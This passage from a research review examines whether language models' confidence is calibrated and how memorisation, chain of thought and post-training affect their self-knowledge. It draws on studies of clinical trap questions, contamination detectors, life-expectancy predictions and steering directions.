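A base model never receives an instruction to make the two match, but its training pushes it in that direction, as Kalai and colleagues also argue. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Imagine a set of questions on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. If c is the probability of the favourite answer, the part of the average penalty that depends on c is

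penalty = −0.6 × ln c − 0.4 × ln(1 − c)

This is 0.696 at c = 0.7 and 0.673 at c = 0.6, so the model would do better by lowering its confidence.

Making "Paris" less likely overall is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. It has to adjust its probabilities from the first word of the reply, before the wording is settled. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone that about 70% of its replies would mean Paris. It needs to predict how its answers would be distributed, but not which answer is right.

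Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its penalty. The rest of their argument is less certain, because they assume that training finds any correction that is easy to learn, and they prove only a simplified version of the claim that foresight makes these corrections easy.

### Three predictions and their results

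The theory led Nakkiran and colleagues to three predictions:

1. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, in a few words or a sentence.
2. Post-training based on rewards or preferences can break this calibration, because it no longer minimises the same penalty.
3. Chain of thought can break it too, because a model often cannot foresee where long working will lead.

The study included more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, so this kind of self-knowledge does not require a model to know a lot.

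The table gives the calibration errors of three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on mostly competition-level mathematics. They are measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Post-trained, short answer | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
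| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

All three predictions hold here, but the largest errors should be interpreted cautiously. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, an error of 0.947 means the model was right at most about 5% of the time. The post-trained models may have been especially bad at solving these problems without writing out the steps, or at giving answers in the required form.

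Three versions of Mistral 7B give a cleaner comparison. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on preferences between replies was much worse. Post-training in general is therefore not the problem, at least in this family. Yu, Niu and colleagues, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, give an explanation close to Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring: rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right do not penalise a model for being confident when it is wrong.

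Chain of thought unexpectedly made base models underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer among 50 replies was almost always right, but often far fewer than all 50 gave it. This miscalibration is the opposite of the overconfidence that Kale and Nadadur blame on memorisation.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested foresight itself. They trained a small set of extra weights to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone, and measured the remaining gap:

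gap = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of the model's replies that give answer a, q(a) is the predicted share, and the sum runs over all answers. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of reply, models with a small gap were also well calibrated. There were only 15 combinations, and most of those with large gaps used chain of thought, so the result partly repeats the third prediction.

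### What foresight has to do with memory

A model should generally be able to predict its own answers more easily when it recalls them than when it derives them. If it has stored the capital of France, it can answer "Paris" immediately, but it may have to work through a long calculation before it can predict the result. If so, models should be better calibrated when they recall answers. This interpretation goes beyond the paper, which compares direct answers with chain of thought and does not check whether the models had stored the answers.

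The results on mathematics also count against a simple version of the claim that self-knowledge depends on memory. Base models were well calibrated when they answered competition problems directly, although they are unlikely to have stored most of those answers. A model can apparently predict that its guesses will vary, so stored answers may be one source of self-knowledge but are not the only one.

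The theory is also consistent with the failures on altered problems. It applies to questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions. They add that a model can be calibrated on two kinds of question at once if it can easily tell them apart. So a model that doesn't notice a riddle has changed could be calibrated on riddles overall but overconfident about the altered ones.

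### Stated confidence after a chain of thought

The third prediction seems to conflict with the results in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study compared six reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary post-trained models built from the same four base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence classes for each answer. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons.

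The table shows three of these comparisons on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions.

| Model family | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (reasoning version: R1-Distill) | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.749 | 0.763 |

The count of 33 may not be exact. The published results for Qwen3's thinking mode and for another model, QwQ, are identical in all 16 figures given for both. This suggests a copying error, so the six comparisons for one of the two models may be wrong. The other model families still support the main finding.

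Better accuracy does not explain the improvement. On a second set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 answered 57% correctly and the ordinary version 64%, but the reasoning version had the lower ECE and higher AUROC.

One example suggests how a chain of thought might help even when the answer comes from memory. A reasoning model gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", each time Yoon and colleagues interrupted it. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. The model seems to have used related facts to check its answer. This fits the view that self-knowledge depends on memory, but the evidence here came from several memories retrieved in turn rather than from an immediate sense of familiarity.

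Yoon and colleagues found that removing such exploration from the chain of thought made calibration worse. Ordinary models improved when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way.

### Whether the measures explain the conflict

The two groups measured confidence at different times. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues depends on what a model can predict before it writes anything, while Yoon and colleagues asked for confidence after the model had finished reasoning and could use that reasoning in its estimate. To measure accuracy, Nakkiran and colleagues scored the most common of 50 answers, while Yoon and colleagues scored a single answer.

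These choices can reverse a result. For example, a model might attempt each of 100 problems 50 times. On every problem, 30 replies give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones. The model states 90% confidence after each reply.

| Method | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping 50 replies | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Stated confidence in one reply | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

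The same behaviour counts as severe underconfidence by one method and as severe overconfidence by the other.

The groups also tested different models. Nakkiran and colleagues found the clearest damage from chain of thought in base models, which Yoon and colleagues did not test. In the Qwen3 results above, the post-trained models had much smaller errors with chain of thought than without it, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues. Part of that improvement may come from the models solving more of the problems.

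Both findings could therefore be correct. To confirm this, researchers would need to measure both kinds of confidence in the same models on the same questions. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated confidence.

### Factual questions and reasoning questions

If models judge whether they can answer a question by detecting what they have stored, they should be better at judging factual questions than questions that require reasoning. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this without asking models to describe their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model and an imaginary teammate try to get as many questions right as possible between them. The model first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate.

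Ackerman had separately tested which questions each model could answer. A model with good self-knowledge should keep those and pass on the rest. The main measure was the partial correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results, after accounting for visible signs of difficulty such as a question's topic and length.

Early results seemed to count against the view that self-knowledge depends on memory. An interim report on the project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only two did so on the factual questions in SimpleQA. However, only the science questions were multiple-choice, and a model might recognise a right answer in a list without being able to produce it.

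Ackerman therefore made a version of each set in the other format. In the final results for 17 models released in 2024 and 2025, the difference between factual and reasoning questions was not statistically significant (P = 0.32). The highest partial correlation was about 0.3. A more sensitive measure, based on the spread of a model's probabilities over the answer options, reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, again with no significant difference between the two kinds of question (P = 0.59).

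Other results suggest that the models had only a weak sense of what they had stored. Several passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than the better of its two players could have alone.

A second test came close to measuring the foresight in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. In the Second Chance Game, a model learns that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to give a different one, but it cannot see the earlier answer. It can reliably avoid repeating itself only if it can work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also told them on other runs that the answer had been lost, and calculated

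score = (changes when told "wrong" − changes when told "lost") / (1 − changes when told "lost")

with changes expressed as shares of all questions. A perfect score is 1, and even the best models reached only about half of that. Factual questions again gave no significant advantage (P = 0.09). A model may be able to foresee its answers well enough for calibration without being able to use that information when a task requires it.

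Ackerman speculates that models may lack an equivalent of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in recalling facts, but did not test whether people do better on factual questions in the same games.

These results weaken the memory view but do not refute it. Answering science questions also requires stored facts, so the comparison does not cleanly separate recall from derivation. Ackerman grouped the questions by type rather than by how often their answers appear in training text. A model's self-assessments might be accurate for facts that appear thousands of times in that text and inaccurate for facts that appear once, and an average over all the factual questions would hide the difference.

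## Whether confidence follows past exposure

On two of the three views, a model's confidence depends on what was in its training data. Researchers can test this by altering a familiar problem so that the memorised answer is no longer correct. Accuracy usually falls, and the views differ on whether confidence should fall too.

Kale and Nadadur's argument implies that a model should stay confident on an altered version of a memorised problem, because it takes its success on the original as a sign of skill. It should be less confident on an equally hard problem that resembles nothing it has stored. If training and scoring cause the overconfidence, it should be about the same on both problems. If self-knowledge depends on memory, confidence should follow recognition. Familiar details in an altered problem could then mislead the model, as Karpathy's name did, while a wholly unfamiliar problem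 should lower its confidence.

Comparing altered problems with equally hard new ones would therefore test the argument about training and scoring against both the memory view and Kale and Nadadur's view. To tell the last two apart, researchers would also have to vary how much a model has stored. On the memory view, a model that has stored both a rule and its exceptions should judge itself more accurately, whereas Kale and Nadadur expect a model with more stored answers to be more overconfident.

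Exposure can mean training on a particular question, on many questions of the same type, or on the same wording in other contexts. Only the first can make a model memorise that question.

### The patient without a brain

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual solution keeps a person from finding a better one. The questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual response. A familiar cue might be drowsiness in a patient on blood thinners, which doctors learn to treat as a possible sign of bleeding in the brain.

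One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old on life support who takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. The patient has "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the brain is completely absent. A recording of the brain's electrical activity lacks a rhythm that healthy people have. The options are a CT scan to check for bleeding in the brain, an MRI to check for a stroke, a second recording, plasma and vitamin K to reverse the blood thinner, and asking for more of the patient's history.

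Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the logic of such a case formally. In words, it runs:

- By default, a drowsy patient on blood thinners may have a brain bleed.
- A brain bleed requires a brain.
- This patient has no brain.

The last two statements rule out a brain bleed, so the default no longer applies. The right choice is to ask for more history, such as whether the lethargy is new. GPT-4o chose plasma and vitamin K, explaining that the lethargy and the abnormal recording suggested a possible bleed inside the skull. It avoided the intended trap, the CT scan, but still followed the familiar cue.

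In early 2025, Kim and colleagues reported that the best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored 50% and 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. To estimate confidence, they asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days each time, and counted how often the answers agreed. By this measure, the leading models were overconfident, and smaller models were even more so.

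The method probably exaggerated the problem. Kim and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the models' replies where they could, and a model with little randomness tends to repeat its answer however uncertain it is. Still, accuracy was low and answers were stable on questions with familiar cues.

### Newer models on the same questions

Shidara and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and published the results in January 2026. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.75, against 0.66 for the five physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few physicians. Three other reasoning models also performed about as well as the physicians. Calibration generally improved in the stronger reasoning models, though some overconfidence remained, particularly in smaller models.

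Both failures therefore shrank together. A common cause would explain this: if familiar patterns had produced both the wrong answers and the misplaced confidence, a model that could override those patterns would improve on both counts. General progress would explain it too, partly through simple arithmetic. Shidara and colleagues measured the quality of confidence with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

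The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model's confidence is always 90% and its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Both measures improve a great deal, although the model's confidence has not changed and is still no guide to which answers are wrong. To show that self-knowledge had improved, one would need to know whether the newer models had become less confident in the answers they still got wrong.

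The settings may also have favoured the reasoning models. Researchers cannot turn off the randomness in some of these models' answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, for example, had to leave it on for OpenAI's o3. Randomness makes a model's answers agree less often, which looks like lower confidence.

Shidara and colleagues looked more closely at the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed. They labelled Claude 4.1 Opus "confidently correct" on 55% of these, "confidently incorrect" on 25%, and undecided on the rest, based on how often it was right in 15 attempts at each question. Their statistical rule counts four or fewer right answers as "confidently incorrect", so a model that wavered between several wrong options would get the same label as one that always chose the same wrong one.

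Memorisation could even have helped the newer models. Kim and colleagues put the questions online in early 2025, before several models in the second test came out, so some of those models may have trained on them. The 2026 paper does not test for this.

Neither study gave the models an ordinary version of each case. Without a similar patient who has a brain, there is no way to tell how much, if at all, the missing brain lowered a model's confidence. Shidara and colleagues compared mARC with MMLU-Pro, a general set of exam questions, but the two sets differ in much more than whether the questions contain a trap.

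### Cases that differ in their key evidence

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did provide a paired test, with 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. A language model rewrote each original story, replacing the evidence for one disease with evidence for a rival and leaving most other details unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

The main score, the bias trap rate, is based only on pairs in which a model diagnosed the original case correctly. It is the share of those pairs in which the model wrongly gives the same diagnosis for the altered case. Dividing the published share of pairs with both diagnoses right by the share with the original right gives the model's accuracy on the altered cases in these pairs.

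| Model | Original cases right | Altered: old diagnosis repeated | Altered: right | Altered: some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |

GPT-5's trap rate of 52% is less bad than it looks, because it is close to what random guessing would produce. A model that chose at random between the two diseases would get half of the original cases right and then repeat the old diagnosis in half of the altered ones. However, it would also get half of the altered cases right, and GPT-5 got only 29% right, so the old diagnosis did influence its answers somewhat.

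That pull does not have to come from the original case. A model that favours a common disease whatever the evidence will get the original right whenever that disease is the correct answer, and get the altered version wrong. Chen and colleagues used a language model to write the narratives from a public set of structured patient records, so the tested models had probably not memorised these particular texts, although they had been trained on many cases of the same type.

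Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models become "overconfident in initial intuitions", but they infer this from accuracy. They score only the diagnoses, as MIRAGE scores only verdicts, so a wrong diagnosis counts the same whether the model was hesitant or certain.

Their error analysis gives a hint about how confidence might behave. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the model ignored the key evidence entirely. If a model misses the change, the change cannot lower its confidence. Yet for every pair in the test, at least two of three judge models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had agreed that the altered story pointed to the new disease. So in every pair, GPT-5, Gemini or both had accepted the new diagnosis when it was stated.

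The two medical tests also gave different results on whether more advanced models do better. Stronger reasoning models fell for fewer of the traps in mARC, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had two of the higher trap rates among the 17 systems that Chen and colleagues compared. This may be because mARC's alterations can rule out the familiar answer, as a missing brain rules out a brain bleed, while the changed symptoms in Chen and colleagues' test only make one disease more likely than another.

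### Detecting exposure through confidence

Contamination researchers often assume that exposure raises confidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes detectors that flag unusually high probabilities on the correct continuation of a test question. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) instead adds sample questions from the same test to the prompt. These samples usually raise a model's confidence if the test is new to it, but lower it if the model has memorised the test, apparently because they disrupt recall.

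Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, built a detector that compares each question with a paraphrase. It works as follows:

1. A language model rewords every question in a test but keeps its meaning and its correct answer.
2. The model under examination answers both versions.
3. For each version, the model says whether its own answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence.
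4. A statistical test checks whether confidence is higher on the original wording.

If c and c′ are the confidence on the original and on the paraphrase, the test statistic for n questions is

t = average of (c − c′) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Zhang and colleagues call a test contaminated if p is below 0.05, which means that a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

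The paper explicitly assumes that a model tends to be more confident about questions it has trained on. It also tests the detector on models whose exposure was controlled. Two small models were trained on 1,000 biology questions released after the models, and 400 other questions from the same set were held back. The table gives the p-values.

| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
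|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before training on them | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2, after | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, before | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, after | 0.0002 | 0.75 |

Training on a question evidently made the models more confident when they saw its exact wording than when they saw a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues chose what the models saw in training, so this is better evidence that exposure affects confidence than either medical test provides.

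Zhang and colleagues found extra confidence on paraphrases of questions the model had trained on, but they did not compare accuracy, so this is not evidence of overconfidence. The stored answer still fits the paraphrase, and a model should be more confident about a question it has trained on if it now gets it right more often. The extra confidence may therefore have been fully justified. Other work, including *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), compares confidence with accuracy after fine-tuning that causes memorisation.

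The detector's success also counts against a strong form of Kale and Nadadur's argument. If confidence in a memorised question carried over fully to similar questions, it would carry over to a paraphrase, and the detector would find no gap. The detector does find a gap, so some of the confidence is specific to the original wording. The p-values do not measure how much carried over, and a model could still be too confident about a question whose answer had changed.

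Zhang and colleagues then examined ten open models on six well-known tests. The detector flagged 24 of the 60 combinations, when chance alone would produce about three. Only one model had no flags. Unlike those of the controlled experiment, these results depend on the assumption, because nobody knew what the ten models had trained on. The detector works only on whole tests, so it cannot identify which questions a model has memorised.

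Results in *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the detector measures more than exposure. The team created 5,900 new questions about recent images to replace an older public test. They ran the detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was older than the new questions and so could not have trained on them. Its average confidence was still 0.0060 higher on the original wording than on paraphrases. This gap was tiny but statistically significant, and about half the 0.0118 gap on the old test.

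About half of the old test's gap could therefore have arisen without any exposure to its questions, perhaps because the paraphrases are less clear than the questions they replace. Liu and colleagues also measured gaps of 0.038 to 0.042, more than three times the original gap, on versions of the test with edited images. The gap should not have grown this much if it depended only on stored questions, although the edited versions may contain a different mix of questions. Liu and colleagues treat the method as an indirect signal of contamination, not proof.

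### Misplaced confidence on unseen problems

Akimitsu wrote the questions for the economics exam, so the models could not have seen them before. As described earlier, adding an irrelevant passage lowered the models' accuracy. Each model also rated the problems' difficulty from 1 to 10, in a separate conversation and without solving them. The average rating fell by only 0.18 points when the passage was present. A change this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the models found the problems easier is weak. But the ratings clearly did not rise to match the loss of accuracy.

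Akimitsu argues that the design cancels out memorisation because anything the model had stored about a problem would affect both versions of it. That reasoning is incomplete, because an added passage might disrupt a model's recall of a clean version it had memorised. The fall in accuracy would then be an effect of memorisation. The better safeguard is that the problems had never been public in that form. Models have certainly been trained on many microeconomics exercises of the same type, so they may still have relied on familiar patterns even though the experiment rules out memorised items.

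When the passage was present, models with no reasoning mode lost about 14 points of accuracy and repeated the same answer slightly more often. Models that reason by default lost about 11 points and repeated the same answer slightly less often. If confidence were measured by how often a model repeats its answer, it would appear to have risen in the first group and fallen in the second, even though accuracy dropped in both.

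The passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. The difference is partly due to models already failing many of the hardest problems every time, so their accuracy on those could not fall further. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had solved less than half the time, the relationship between rated difficulty and lost accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

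LifeEval is another test for overconfidence without memorisation. It gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to predict their age at death. The model also states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence changed less than accuracy as the questions got harder, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

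This effect complicates every experiment with altered problems. If an alteration makes a problem harder, accuracy will drop more than confidence even in a model that has memorised nothing. This is another reason to include new problems that are equally hard.

The contamination check in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested for recall of actuarial tables, which contain the facts behind the answers but not the questions. The next table covers all LifeEval responses from eight of the 11 models. Its last column gives overconfidence in percentage points.

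| Model | Responses with strong signs of recalled tables | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0% | 79.8% | 53.0% | +26.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 53.1% | 54.5% | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 63.6% | 53.8% | +9.8 |
| GPT-o3 | 50.1% | 54.1% | 54.2% | −0.1 |
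| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 54.4% | +2.8 |

The three models that recalled the tables most often were among the best calibrated. This is consistent with the idea that memorisation improves calibration, since a model that remembers the death rates can work out how likely its prediction is to be right. But all three are reasoning models, and so is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was just as well calibrated and showed almost no sign of remembering the tables. Reasoning alone might therefore explain the pattern.

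Responses with no sign of the tables were still overconfident overall. Only 116 of them came from the three most exposed models, so the check provides little evidence about those models. It is most informative about models such as Claude Haiku 3, which was severely overconfident. Of its 751 responses, 731 showed no sign of the tables, so recalled tables cannot easily explain its overconfidence.

The results for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, fit the opposite account. Its overconfidence was 18.5 points over all responses but 7.8 points over those that passed the check. The responses that passed were also to easier questions, with average accuracy of 66.3% instead of 53.5%, so the hard-easy effect could have produced much of the difference.

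### Which kind of exposure each study varies

These experiments often appear to conflict because they change different things.

| Study | What varies | Does the familiar answer still fit? | Measure of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues; Shidara and colleagues | Nothing within a question; all questions use a familiar type of cue | No | Agreement over 15 answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Key evidence, within a familiar type of case | No | None |
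| Zhang and colleagues | Exposure to the item, and wording | Yes | Probability of "yes" |
| Akimitsu | Irrelevant text, with no exposure to the item | Yes | Rating of difficulty |
| *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* | Signs of recalled source facts, which differ between responses | Yes | Stated probability |

None of these studies takes an item the model is known to have seen, alters it so that the answer changes, and measures the model's confidence. The medical tests come closest to the situation that Kale and Nadadur describe, but they concern types of case rather than memorised items. The contamination detector varies exposure to items but leaves the answers unchanged.

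*Hubble* (2025) provides some of the missing material. It is a set of open models made for research on memorisation, and the researchers inserted test questions into the training data of some of them. Some questions came from WinoGrande, which contains pairs of sentences that differ slightly and have different answers. In a pair of this kind, one sentence says that a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the other says that "it" is too small. The reader has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Training on one sentence of a pair did not help the models with the other.

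Exposure to an item can therefore improve accuracy on that item while leaving a nearly identical one unsolved. The *Hubble* results concern accuracy, not confidence. If the models' confidence rose on the twins as well as on the inserted sentences, exposure to one item would have caused overconfidence on another. If it rose only on the inserted sentences, the models would have distinguished them from their twins, and the last step in Kale and Nadadur's argument would fail for these models.

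## Whether a model can tell recall from derivation

Kale and Nadadur's argument depends on models having no reliable signal of whether they recalled an answer or derived it. A model with such a signal could lower its confidence whenever it applied a stored solution to a problem that looked slightly different. Researchers can seldom tell from a written answer how the model produced it, so they have looked for the signal in models' internal activity, mostly using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from that activity.

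Finding that a model's activity differs between recall and derivation would not settle whether memorisation and missing self-knowledge are linked. The activity might still look the same for true and false memories. It might also contain information that a researcher can read but that doesn't affect the confidence the model reports.

### A direction that separates reasoning questions from memory questions

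The direction that Hong and colleagues found, which closely tracks how much reasoning a question needs, is the best-known candidate for a mark of derivation. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of a question, just before the answer began, and calculated

direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

The reasoning questions were school mathematics problems and the exam questions that GPT-4o had rated above 0.5 for reasoning. The memory questions were the remaining exam questions, factual questions from the PopQA dataset, and humanities questions from a Chinese exam. In three of the four model families tested, the base model and its post-trained version gave very similar results, so the direction probably forms during the initial training on text.

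They then added a multiple of this direction to the models' activity while the models answered, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the features for names. A positive multiple moves a model towards its typical state on reasoning questions, and a negative one towards its typical state on memory questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the addition.

| Base model | Exam questions, memory | PopQA | Exam questions, reasoning | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
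|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The direction evidently affects the models' behaviour, although most of the gains outside the exam questions are small. Hong and colleagues chose whether to add or subtract the direction for each type of question and tuned the amount on separate questions, so the model did not have to identify which approach a question needed. The figures compare each model only with its unmodified version. Repeating the test with a random direction, tuned in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from tuning.

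Hong and colleagues define memorisation as poor performance on altered versions of familiar problems, which is close to the definition used here. But they sorted the questions by test set and by GPT-4o's ratings, and neither shows whether a model can solve altered versions. The direction therefore separates types of question. A model could still have memorised the solution to any of the mathematics problems.

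In one experiment, Hong and colleagues used altered problems from GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problems from GSM8K and generates 50 versions of each, with different numbers and other details. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell further on the altered problems than on GSM8K, where a slight push even helped a little. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly recalling its solutions, which would be memorisation in the strict sense. Another possible explanation is that the models solved the altered problems less securely, so any disturbance lowered accuracy more.

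### Word choice and mixed answers

The direction might also reflect the words in the questions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the comparison on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but a classifier given only the words of each question, and nothing from the model, reached 0.991. In an earlier version of the test that did not match question lengths, the number of tokens alone gave 0.994.

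Hong and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their direction worked in English and Chinese, and for multiple-choice and open questions, so it cannot depend on a few English words. It could still depend on subject matter, because mathematics made up much of the reasoning group and none of the facts in PopQA require calculation.

The direction may also change during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) uses a direction of this kind to guide reinforcement learning and keeps it fixed throughout, assuming that training preserves the general layout of the model's activity. Nabi compared the small Qwen model with a public version that had been through reinforcement learning. A probe could still separate the two groups of questions perfectly, but it used a very different direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they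 are at right angles, averaged 0.45. That version had not trained with the fixed direction, so the result does not prove that the method fails, but a probe fitted before reinforcement learning might be inaccurate afterwards.

A single label for each question also hides the way recall and derivation mix within an answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for this mixture in OLMo 2, whose training data are public. For each token in a chain of thought, they took the 20 likeliest candidates and calculated

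local score = rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and how often each follows the same words in the training data

Two similar scores measure associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. In one example, a model asked to count how often a fruit appeared in a list wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the score for association with the question was 0.03. The model had apparently completed a common phrase instead of reporting its count.

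Among wrong tokens, the local score was the highest of the three in up to 67% of cases. This does not mean memorisation caused 67% of the errors, because a score can be the highest even when all three are weak. The scores also measure how common a sequence of words is, not whether the model stored a particular item. But the example still illustrates the problem for any mark of recall, because one number in a derivation can come from a stored phrase when the steps around it do not.

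The same study found that writing out steps can impair recall. OLMo 2 correctly capitalised 87.5% of well-known book titles when asked directly, but only 26.7% when it wrote a chain of thought first. The model had a good stored answer for most of these titles, but its chain of thought did not lead it to use that answer.

### False answers that resemble true memories

Even a perfect sign that a model had recalled an answer would not tell a user whether the answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity separates true answers from false ones. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them.

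If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is wrong, because he was born in Honolulu. But the answer rests on a real association, since Obama's name often appears near Chicago in ordinary text. If a model has stored nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, it is only guessing. Cheang and colleagues call the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated hallucination.

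To sort the errors, they interfered with attention, the mechanism through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. They blocked attention to the subject of each sentence, such as Obama's name, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved:

shift = ½ Σ p(w) log(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ Σ q(w) log(q(w)/m(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of token w before and after the block, and m(w) is the average of the two. The shift is zero if the block changes nothing. An error counted as associated if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

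| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

About one in six of Llama's errors were associated hallucinations, but the share was higher for famous subjects. Among subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. Among the least viewed subjects, 1% of answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated.

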